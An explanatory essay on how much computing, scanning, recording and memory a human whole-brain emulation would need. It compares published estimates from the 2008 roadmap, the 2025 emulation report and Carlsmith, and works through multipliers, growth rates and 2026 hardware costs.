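# How much must technology improve to make human brain emulation possible within thirty years?

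## What does a hundredfold or a millionfold increase mean here?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal processes. To make one, researchers would map a brain's nerve cells (neurons) and the junctions between them (synapses), turn the map into software, and run it, probably with a simulated body. Nobody has emulated a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. There are models that cover every neuron of a worm, a larval fish or a fruit fly, but Schons calls them basic in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

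An estimate of the improvement still needed may be a single factor, such as a hundredfold or a millionfold. Neither number means much unless the reader knows what has to improve and from what starting point.

### Emulation and simulation

The usual definition of emulation comes from a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the technical plan that followed, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation produces those results by mimicking the system's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of description.

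Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. A rule f gives the brain's next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g gives its outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if, from a matching starting state, it turns the same inputs into the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if its internal rule is also f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

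This test, read strictly, is probably too hard for any model of a brain to pass. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error at the start grows until the model no longer behaves like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest an easier test, in which the model's errors only have to stay smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the model does something the original might have done.

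*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a diary. A language model trained on someone's diary can learn to write like that person. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine its writer's brain. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. The report also calls a model "whole" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

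A machine that only has to match a brain's outputs may need much less computing than one that has to run the brain's internal process, so an estimate of the computing needed to match a brain's abilities may be much too low for emulation. It also matters whether the goal is to emulate a generic human brain or a particular person's. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many people, and treats copying one person's memories and personality as a further, more speculative step.

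### The four inputs

An emulation needs models of how neurons work, a scan of the wiring, recordings of living neurons, and computing.

A neuron model is a formula that converts the signals arriving at a cell into the signals it sends out. It contains adjustable numbers, such as the strength of each synapse or the time the cell takes to recover after firing. According to Schons, even a single model neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of these numbers, and a detailed one often has millions. Researchers get the wiring by scanning dead tissue, which they cut into very thin slices, photograph under a microscope and reassemble in software. They then tune the numbers until the model neurons fire like the real ones, using recordings from living animals made with electrodes or with proteins that light up when a cell is active. The computer has to hold all of this in memory and update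 it fast enough.

A fruit-fly model from 2024 shows the parts working together. According to Schons, a group at UC Berkeley used the full wiring diagram of about 140,000 neurons to simulate how activity spread from the taste neurons in response to sugar. The simulated firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model did not fly, learn or socialise.

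Not everyone counts recordings among the basic requirements. Sandberg and Bostrom name three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. In his 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson similarly asks for computers, scans and good models of each cell type. Hanson, like Sandberg and Bostrom, assumes that the scan will reveal enough to set the numbers in the neuron models. Zanichelli and colleagues are less confident, and consider recording as important as scanning, because wiring data alone leaves many of those numbers undetermined. They also want recordings to check the finished model. The disagreement is unresolved, and it matters because recordings are much harder to get from a large brain than scans.

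### The multiplier

The multiplier is the capability that an emulation requires divided by the capability available at a stated date and budget:

M = R / B

where R is the requirement and B the baseline. The division is trivial, but R and B leave a lot of room for choice.

The size of the increase depends on how much hardware it is measured against. The University of Manchester's *A real-time simulation of the human brain* allows ten instructions for each connection between neurons and estimates that a simulation needs 10¹⁷ instructions per second. An ordinary processor of the time delivered 10⁹, so the increase needed over one processor is a hundred millionfold. The page also predicts that processors will become ten times faster within ten years, at which point ten million of them would be enough, at perhaps $100 each or $1 billion in total. If processors already cost $100 each at the time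 of the estimate, a buyer with $1 billion could have bought ten million of them and needed only a tenfold increase.

Four things have to be fixed before M has a value: the level of detail, the budget, the running speed and the starting date.

A model's level of detail is the finest structure it represents, which can range from groups of neurons to single molecules. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that simulating a neuron as several electrically distinct compartments takes roughly 100 times as much computation as simulating it as a single unit, called a point neuron. The choice of neuron model can therefore create or remove a hundredfold gap. The post estimates that simulating a human brain in real time with five-compartment neurons would require 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second), then argues that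 better programming would cut this to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The lower range deserves some caution because it rests on one of the post's appendices, which the post describes as mostly written by Claude, an AI model.

For the budget, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives two convenient reference points in a study of what it takes to match the brain's task performance. A V100 graphics chip delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000, and the Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10¹⁷ for about $1 billion. Against the requirement of 1.4 × 10¹⁹, the first budget leaves a multiplier of 140,000 and the second a multiplier of 35. With the optimised requirement, the billion-dollar multiplier falls to somewhere between 0.75 and 2.5, so on raw arithmetic the gap nearly disappears. (Memory is a separate matter.)

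The processing needed also depends on the emulation's speed. Hanson assumes that the cost of an emulation rises roughly in line with its speed, so one that runs at half the speed of a brain needs about half the processing. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* puts the slowest emulations at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. At a millionth of human speed, a millionfold shortage of processing would not prevent emulation, but simulating one second would take more than eleven days. Real time, in which a simulated second takes a second, is the natural standard for comparing estimates.

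The starting date matters because the required multiplier shrinks as computers improve. The roboticist Hans Moravec, writing on Edge, calculated that matching the brain's functions would take about 100 trillion calculations per second, or about a million of the PCs of his day. The single $10,000 chip above runs at that speed, if one calculation counts as one FLOP. His millionfold gap has closed, but nobody has an emulation. One reason is that his figure assumed a model at the scale of the small circuits that detect edges in an image. Such a model doesn't reproduce individual neurons, so it isn't an emulation in the strict sense.

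Published numbers yield multipliers near a hundred and near a million, but for different quantities. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of real time, which suggests a 120-fold shortfall in speed. Schons points out that they had to guess at much of the wiring and gave each neuron five to ten times too few synapses. He also says that the chips spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another, so 120 times as many chips might not have reached real time, even though the rule of proportional cost implies they would.

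For scanning, Bangor University's *When will I be able to upload my brain to a computer?* (2022) compares the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons with those in a cubic millimetre of tissue that researchers had already imaged, and gets a factor of a million. That factor measures how much bigger the job is, not how much cheaper or faster the microscopes have to become. Schons calculates that mapping a human brain's wiring for $1 billion would require a price of $0.01 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent work on small animals, so the cost per neuron would have to fall by a factor of 10,000. With a budget of $10 billion, the factor would be about 1,000.

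The best optical recording methods follow about a million cells 20 times a second, which gives 20 million samples per second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would give 17.2 trillion, on Schons's figures, or 860,000 times as many. Researchers may never have to close this gap if they can learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, as Zanichelli and colleagues hope. If that fails, the gap is very serious. The remaining input, the neuron models, has no obvious unit for a multiplier.

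### From a multiplier to a growth rate

How long a hundredfold or millionfold increase takes depends on the rate of growth. If a capability doubles every d years, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in T years. An M-fold increase takes log₂M doublings, so to achieve it within T years, the capability must double every T / log₂M years, which is equivalent to a yearly growth rate of M^(1/T) − 1.

To improve a hundredfold in thirty years, a capability has to double 6.6 times (log₂100), or once every 4.5 years, which is growth of 16.6% a year. A millionfold gain takes 19.9 doublings, one every 18 months, or growth of 58.5% a year.

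| Gain over thirty years | Doublings | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 9.0 years | 8.0% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 4.5 years | 16.6% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.0 years | 25.9% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 2.3 years | 35.9% |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 1.8 years | 46.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1.5 years | 58.5% |

At a steady rate of growth, a millionfold increase takes three times as long as a hundredfold increase, because a million is 100 × 100 × 100. A technology that doubles every 18 months improves a hundredfold in ten years and a millionfold in thirty. One that doubles every 4.5 years takes ninety years to improve a millionfold.

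The same compounding turns a modest difference in yearly rates into a large gap. The faster technology is ahead by 36% after one year, by a factor of about 22 after ten, and by a factor of 10,000 after thirty. Small errors in a measured trend also compound. If the slower rate were 20% instead of 16.6%, the thirty-year gain would be 237-fold instead of 100-fold. Growth does not have to be steady, because the total gain depends only on the average yearly rate over the thirty years.

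Sandberg and Bostrom propose using trends in this way to find the earliest year in which a given sum of money buys enough capability for a given level of detail. The method also shows how much uncertainty about neurons affects that date. Point neurons may be enough, or an emulation may need compartments, which take 100 times as much computing. Needing compartments would delay the date by about ten years if computing doubles every 18 months, or by about thirty years, the whole period in question, if it doubles every 4.5 years.

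Higher spending can close part of the gap. If spending on the project rises tenfold over the thirty years, and ten times the money buys ten times the capability, then with a hundredfold gap the technology itself needs to improve only tenfold, or 8% a year. The same increase in spending helps much less with a millionfold gap, where the required growth falls only from 58.5% to 46.8% a year.

The input that needs the largest increase may not be the one that takes longest, because the inputs improve at different rates. An input that must improve M-fold and doubles every d years takes d × log₂M years, and the slowest input sets the earliest possible date. A millionfold gap in a technology that doubles every year closes in about twenty years, while a hundredfold gap in one that doubles every five years takes about thirty-three. This assumes that work on all the inputs can proceed at once. *Will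 whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes a reasonable case that much of it cannot, because researchers need working neuron models before they can learn much from a test on a mouse brain, and would want that test to succeed before they scan a human.

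## How much computation would a human brain emulation need?

Published figures for the computing power of a human brain range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second. Most come from one simple multiplication. They differ so much because researchers disagree about what a model has to simulate, and because some of the figures were not meant to estimate how much computation an emulation would need.

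### Multiplying it out

A computer cannot follow a neuron continuously. It calculates the state of every part of the model at one instant, moves forward by a small step of time and calculates everything again. In a network of simple neurons nearly all the parts are synapses, so the computing requirement is roughly

FLOP/s = N × s × u × k

where N is the number of neurons, s the number of synapses per neuron, u the number of updates per second and k the number of arithmetic operations in each update.

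Researchers broadly agree on the number of neurons (N), about 86 billion, but not on the number of synapses per neuron (s). Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues mention 8,000 to 30,000 for individual mammalian neurons, but they don't settle on a human total in their web summary. The Fudan simulation had 600 per neuron. Schons considers that five to ten times too few, which implies 3,000 to 6,000.

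The number of updates depends on how closely the model has to follow a spike, the electrical pulse a neuron uses to signal. A spike lasts about a millisecond, and modellers usually take steps of 0.1 to 1 millisecond, or 1,000 to 10,000 updates per second. Sandberg and Bostrom allow ten operations per update for a simple synapse.

With 5,000 synapses per neuron and steps of one millisecond, the sum is

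8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 5,000 × 1,000 × 10 = 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

Simulating the neurons adds very little computation. In a 2004 comparison that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated that the simplest spiking neuron takes five operations per millisecond to simulate. Simulating 86 billion of them would take 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of the total. A simulated body and a convincing virtual environment would also add little, at several hundred trillion FLOP/s on Sandberg and Bostrom's figures.

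The total depends heavily on the assumptions. Using time steps of 0.1 milliseconds raises it to 4.3 × 10¹⁹, and also assuming 30,000 synapses per neuron raises it to 2.6 × 10²⁰. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil arrived at a lower figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ by assuming 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second for each connection. The highest of these estimates is more than 10,000 times the lowest, even without a more detailed model of the neuron.

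The sum also describes a wasteful program that recalculates every synapse a thousand times a second, even though most synapses are idle at any given moment. An event-driven program recalculates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each neuron fires once a second, the synapses in the example need 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a thousand times less. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this method to reduce computation by up to a few orders of magnitude, but by less in dense networks that fire often, where the program has to manage a long queue of events.

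Sandberg and Bostrom, however, expect event-driven programs to run about as fast as ordinary ones. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because their ordinary program already updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, though it updates every neuron at every step. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, 10,000 synapses per neuron and one spike per second, each neuron needs 10,000 updates and 10,000 spike deliveries per second, so skipping updates to idle neurons saves little. Either way, a network of point neurons could probably run on much less than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if simple synapses are good enough.

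### The roadmap's levels

Simple synapses may not be good enough. A real neuron has long branches, many kinds of ion channel (pores that let charged atoms through its membrane) and a complicated internal chemistry, and any of these might affect when it fires. To organise the possibilities, Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels that John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants, had introduced there. From level 4 downwards, each level generally keeps what the previous one tracks and adds something finer. They give these requirements for a human brain:

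| Level | What the model tracks | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2. Brain regions | Connections among about 100,000 regions | no estimate | no estimate | 0.00003 |
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
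| 4. Spiking network | Spikes of single neurons, changing states of synapses | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in parts of each neuron | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, gene expression | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8. Protein complexes | States of assembled proteins | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
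| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes sit inside the cell | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10. Single molecules | Position and motion of 10²⁵ molecules | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | 10¹³ to 10²⁰ | no estimate | no estimate |

Between levels 4 and 5 the computing requirement rises ten-thousandfold while the memory hardly changes. The reason is the neuron model. A typical level 4 model uses integrate-and-fire neurons, which treat the cell membrane as a simple electrical circuit. The voltage V follows one equation,

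τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R × I

where I is the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, V₀ the resting voltage and τ the time the voltage takes to settle. When V crosses a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets the voltage.

Level 5 models use the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the separate sodium, potassium and leakage currents and how the channels open and close as the voltage changes. Izhikevich estimated that solving them takes 1,200 operations per millisecond, 240 times as many as the simplest spiking neuron model. A level 5 model solves the equations separately in each compartment of the neuron, and Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10,000 compartments per neuron.

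Izhikevich's own model may produce similar behaviour with less computation. It has two variables, needs 13 operations per millisecond and, by his own scoring, reproduces 21 of the features on his list, against 19 for Hodgkin-Huxley. Sandberg and Bostrom think such simplified models might be good enough for an emulation, provided the details inside the neuron don't matter for things like the exact timing of spikes. But Zanichelli and colleagues, citing later work by Skocik and Long, report that Izhikevich's model can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond when the user wants high accuracy or short time steps, which could eliminate much of the hundredfold saving.

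Two of the table's entries don't match the product of their listed factors. For level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom list 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ rather than 10¹⁸. For level 5, they list 10¹⁵ compartments at 1,000 operations per millisecond, which makes 10²¹ operations per second. The printed 10²² appears to come from counting the full thousand operations at each of the ten steps in a millisecond. Their appendix also estimates the total for 10¹⁵ compartments, using 1,200 operations each, and gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸, apparently because it treats operations per millisecond as operations per second. Correcting the units brings that estimate to about 10²¹ as well.

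The same entry in the appendix gives a memory requirement of 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, although 14 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ compartments is only 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger number as the top of the roadmap's range for storage. Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". A factor of ten makes little difference in a table that covers 28 orders of magnitude, but it matters a lot when judging whether a hundredfold improvement is enough.

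From level 6 down, the figures are probably too high for a well-written program. The figures for levels 6 to 8 are based on updating every concentration or protein state 10,000 times a second, at 1,000 operations per update, but a program could update the slow-changing ones much less often. Sandberg and Bostrom say that shortcuts in the algorithms might reduce the requirements drastically.

No shortcut of that kind is likely to make level 10 feasible. Simulations that follow individual atoms usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on the best machines, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it currently unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect atomic simulations to help indirectly, by supplying numbers for coarser models.

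### What the workshop expected

Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the participants of the 2007 workshop on which level an emulation would need. The consensus appeared to be level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought an emulation might need elements of levels 8 and 9 at first, but that most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics.

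Fiala expected that an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture the features specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture the full contribution of ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and random variation at synapses to the brain's computation. Others thought the individual features would need at least level 5.

The three consensus levels correspond to 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the figures AI Impacts (2015) highlights in its summary of the roadmap. Even these consensus levels span a ten-millionfold range, which is wider than the gap between a hundredfold and a millionfold multiplier. The poll is also weak evidence. The roadmap's acknowledgements list only thirteen workshop participants, and they had come to discuss how to build an emulation, so they may have been more hopeful than neuroscientists in general.

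A coarser model needs less computation, but Sandberg and Bostrom point out that its builders have to understand more. The mechanics of molecules are well known, but simulating a whole brain at that level would take an infeasible amount of computation. A model made of brain regions would need a theory of what each region computes, and nobody has one. Levels 4 to 6 are a compromise between these extremes.

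### The two cases in the 2025 report

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and work out two reference cases instead of a full scale. They follow Skocik and Long in counting the operations for each neuron and synapse, then multiply by how many of each the brain has.

The simpler case uses integrate-and-fire point neurons. Each spike that reaches a synapse produces a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve called an alpha function. The more complex case uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments and Tsodyks-Markram dynamic synapses. Each dynamic synapse has a limited pool of resources that runs down with use and recovers over time, so its effect depends on its recent history.

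In their web summary, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation would need about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but they do not say which case they mean. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for the five-compartment case. Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives 10¹⁹ for a simulation with the simplest possible neurons. But he also estimates that a simple neuron takes one to ten million operations per second, and at that rate 86 billion neurons would need only 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The 10¹⁹ figure therefore seems to fit the five-compartment case better.

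The 2025 figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ is about 700 times lower than the 10²² that Sandberg and Bostrom give for electrophysiology, even though both are for compartment models that use Hodgkin-Huxley equations. A factor of ten seems to come from the unit error, and the remaining factor of about 70 comes from the number of compartments.

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate uses 10¹⁵ compartments, about one per synapse, with a full Hodgkin-Huxley calculation for each. Using five compartments per neuron gives only 4.3 × 10¹¹, about 2,300 times fewer. At Izhikevich's 1,200 operations per millisecond for each compartment, these would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, less than a twentieth of the 2025 total. Nearly all the rest must go to synapses, which is about three operations per synapse at every 0.1-millisecond step if each neuron has 5,000 synapses. Because synapses account for most of the computation, using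 2,300 times fewer compartments doesn't reduce the total 2,300-fold.

This breakdown is reconstructed from Izhikevich's figures, and Zanichelli and colleagues may have used somewhat different ones, but it gives an idea of how the total would respond to changes. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly detailed models could need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500, the compartments would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the total would rise roughly fivefold, to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, if the synapses needed the same amount of computation as before.

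Event-driven programming would reduce the total computation, but not below what the compartments need, because Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously and need updates even when no spike arrives. By Izhikevich's figures, it could reduce the total by a factor of at most about 27. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a saving of several orders of magnitude even for these neurons, which would require a neuron model with considerably less computation. The LessWrong post's range for an optimised program, 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, is about what we would expect from the breakdown.

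Zanichelli and colleagues think that two to five compartments per neuron are enough in many situations, because that many can represent how signals in a neuron's branches interact with signals in its body. They don't claim that this holds for every neuron, and they don't treat five as an upper bound.

Both cases also omit glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond), and the long-term changes in synapses that store what a brain learns. Without those synaptic changes, the model could not form new memories. It would therefore fail Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for a generic human emulation, which includes the full human capacity to learn, even if every neuron fired correctly from one moment to the next. The figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ is best read as the computation needed to run a fairly detailed brain model that cannot learn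 anything permanently.

### Matching the brain's abilities

Discussions of brain emulation often cite a much lower estimate from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. The 10¹⁵ figure is 14,000 times lower than the five-compartment estimate and ten million times lower than the roadmap's entry for electrophysiology.

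Carlsmith wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when AI systems might be able to perform the same tasks as people. Any program that performs those tasks would count, whether or not it contains anything like a neuron. He adds that the right software may be very hard to create, and that his estimates assume enough memory and fast enough connections to keep the processors busy.

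He relies mainly on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. From this he estimates a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also scales up from parts of the brain, such as the retina, whose job artificial systems can already roughly do, but he gives those results less weight because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

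Carlsmith used the brain's energy supply to get an upper bound. Landauer's principle in physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain's supply limits how many bits it can erase per second. He thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this bound, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. He also mentions a fourth approach, based on how much information moves around the brain, but hasn't checked its results.

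Carlsmith acknowledges weaknesses in his estimate. He is a philosopher by training, and although he consulted more than 30 experts, he suspects that the way he found them favoured people who believe the requirements are low. His median of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s applies to one type of brain model, and he does not present it as the brain's true computational equivalent.

People easily confuse Carlsmith's question with the question about emulation because his mechanistic method looks just like the multiplication at the start of this section. The two questions differ in the test that the finished model has to pass. Suppose some chemical detail inside neurons affects which childhood holiday a person remembers on hearing a song, but not how well people reason, speak or plan. Carlsmith can ignore that detail, but someone emulating that person has to include it.

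Lists of estimates add to the confusion by mixing different kinds. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the roadmap's emulation figures alongside two estimates that don't indicate how much computation it would take to reproduce the brain's internal processes. The engineer Eric Drexler compared narrow AI tasks with tasks that parts of the brain perform and concluded that the brain's basic capacity is below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. AI Impacts' own estimate starts from how quickly the brain passes signals along its connections and converts that into FLOP/s using the typical ratio between the two in computers, giving 0.9 × 10¹⁶ to 33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's own appendix has the same mixture, with Moravec's estimate scaled up from the retina next to estimates based on counts of synapses and proteins.

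The two questions have even been mixed together in the research. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Carlsmith for their claim that a few compartments probably capture the computing done in a neuron's branches. Carlsmith's argument is about what is enough to perform tasks, but the paper uses it to support a modelling choice in an estimate for emulation, which must meet a higher standard.

The two questions could still have similar answers. If point neurons are enough, an event-driven emulation would need about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on the figures above, which is within Carlsmith's range. If emulation needs level 5 or 6, anyone who takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the requirement will underestimate the multiplier by a factor of hundreds at least, even if the program is well optimised.

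### How to find out which level suffices

A brain model is detailed enough if finer processes affect the brain's behaviour only through quantities the model already tracks. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A program that emulates an old computer can ignore the electric currents in its chips, which matter only through the ones and zeros they represent. Turbulent water lacks this separation because small eddies keep affecting large ones. If the brain were like that at every scale, they say, emulation would be infeasible.

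There is some evidence against very coarse models. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's decision about what it had sensed. A level 3 model, which averages over groups of neurons, might miss an effect like that. The experiment doesn't show whether a model also needs compartments or proteins.

Researchers could find out how much detail an emulation needs by simulating the same small circuit at several levels of detail and comparing the results. Sandberg and Bostrom propose starting with a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution, then removing detail until its behaviour changes noticeably. If a circuit with 500 compartments per neuron behaves just like one with five, the other 495 add computation unnecessarily. But this only works if the gold standard is correct, so researchers also have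 to check it against a living animal.

Zanichelli and colleagues would do this first in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individuals. Researchers could then fit models with different levels of detail to part of the data and see which best predicts the rest. Schons also argues for settling the matter by experiment instead of expert opinion, and thinks an emulation programme on this scale would cost about $100 million.

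The results could easily mislead. A detailed model has many more adjustable numbers than a simple one, and if researchers have to guess most of them, it may predict worse even though the details matter in a real brain. A simple model may also fit the recordings for the wrong reasons, because quite different sets of numbers can reproduce the same recorded activity, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain.

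The best way to compare models of a brain circuit is to interfere with the circuit. Researchers can use light to switch chosen neurons on or off, putting the circuit into states that would not arise naturally, and then see which model predicts the response. A model that has only learned the circuit's usual patterns should predict it badly.

The measurements also have to be fast enough. ZAPBench, one of the most advanced current tests, scores models on how well they predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons of a larval zebrafish, given the previous 10 seconds. The recordings sample activity once per second, but spikes last about a millisecond. Two models could predict different timings for nearly every spike and still get similar scores, so a test like this probably can't distinguish between levels 4 and 5. Learning is also difficult to measure, because the relevant changes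 in synapses can take hours or days, much longer than most recordings.

A clear result in a fly might not hold for humans, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated branches. Five compartments might be enough to model a fly's neuron but too few for a person's. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison in at least parts of the mouse brain before relying on the result for humans. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the first emulations may have to include more detail than later ones, because their builders won't yet know what they can safely leave out.

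## How far is today's hardware from the requirement?

In 2026, $1 billion of chips could do the arithmetic needed to run a human brain made of point neurons. The same chips would be about seven times too slow for the five-compartment model and 5,000 times too slow for the roadmap's electrophysiology level. Storing the data for hundreds of trillions of synapses and sending spikes between chips is harder than the arithmetic, and the largest simulations so far have run much more slowly than would be expected from their arithmetic alone.

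### Arithmetic speed

A chip's advertised speed can be a poor guide to how fast it runs a brain model. Nvidia's H100, a graphics chip that AI companies use widely, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only with special circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers. Each neuron connects to only a few thousand of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so a grid of all possible connections would be almost entirely zeros, and the special circuits would spend nearly all their time multiplying by zero. The H100's ordinary circuits perform 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32-bit precision, about a fifteenth of the speed of the special circuits.

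Older comparisons have the same problem. Open Philanthropy's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a $10,000 V100 chip includes the special circuits. At that speed, a single chip would be about 140,000 times too slow for the five-compartment model. Without the special circuits, the V100 performs about 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which makes it about 900,000 times too slow.

$1 million buys 33 H100s at $30,000 each, which together perform 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The newer B200 performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s with its ordinary circuits. If it costs $40,000, $1 million buys 25, which together perform 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The B200 is therefore no better value for this kind of arithmetic, though it has more than twice the memory. Both prices are rough because large buyers negotiate their own, and neither price includes servers, networking or electricity.

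Each number in the table is a requirement divided by what the hardware delivers. A number below 1 means the hardware is, in theory, fast enough to run the model in real time.

| Hardware | FLOP/s | Point neurons (10¹⁸) | Five compartments (1.4 × 10¹⁹) | Electrophysiology (10²²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million of H100s | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 450 | 6,300 | 4.5 million |
| $1 million of B200s | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 500 | 7,000 | 5 million |
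| El Capitan supercomputer | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 0.6 | 8 | 5,700 |
| $1 billion of H100s | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.45 | 6.3 | 4,500 |
| $1 billion of B200s | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.5 | 7 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 H100s | 6.7 × 10¹⁸ | 0.15 | 2.1 | 1,500 |
| 500,000 B200s | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.03 | 0.35 | 250 |

El Capitan, an American government supercomputer, is a useful check on the chip prices. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for such a machine. At that price, El Capitan would provide 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s per $1 billion. This is close to the figure for chips alone, but El Capitan's speed was measured with a test of dense arithmetic, which suits it much better than a brain model would.

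The row for 100,000 H100s corresponds to the first version of Colossus, a cluster built by the AI company xAI. Zanichelli and colleagues credit it with more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s and conclude that emulating a human brain is not beyond such systems. But that speed again depends on the special circuits. With ordinary arithmetic, Colossus reaches only about half the speed the five-compartment model needs. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, as Zanichelli and colleagues assume, would roughly double the H100's ordinary speed and bring Colossus to about the required speed.

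The cluster in the last row is roughly the size of the largest AI data centres of 2026. It could do more than enough arithmetic for the five-compartment model, but the chips alone would cost $20 billion.

For electrophysiology, even the largest cluster is 250 times too slow. A slower emulation would still be possible in theory. With $1 billion of B200s, simulating one second would take about 83 minutes, which might be fast enough to test whether a model works but not to hold a conversation with it.

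### Memory and communication

To update a synapse, a chip has to fetch the synapse's data from memory, do a few operations and write the result back. Fetching usually takes much longer than the arithmetic.

Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), nearly all of it for synapses. At 5,000 synapses per neuron, a brain has 4.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and storing a single 32-bit number for each takes 1.7 petabytes. A dynamic synapse needs at least four such numbers, or 6.9 petabytes in total. That is close to the 8 petabytes that Sandberg and Bostrom give for a spiking network.

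An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and a B200 has about 180, so $1 billion buys 2.7 petabytes in H100s or 4.5 petabytes in B200s. The El Capitan supercomputer has 5.4 petabytes. The memory multiplier is therefore between 0.2 and 2.6 at $1 billion, and between about 200 and 2,600 at $1 million. These gaps are much smaller than the arithmetic gaps for detailed models, because extra compartments add far more calculation than data.

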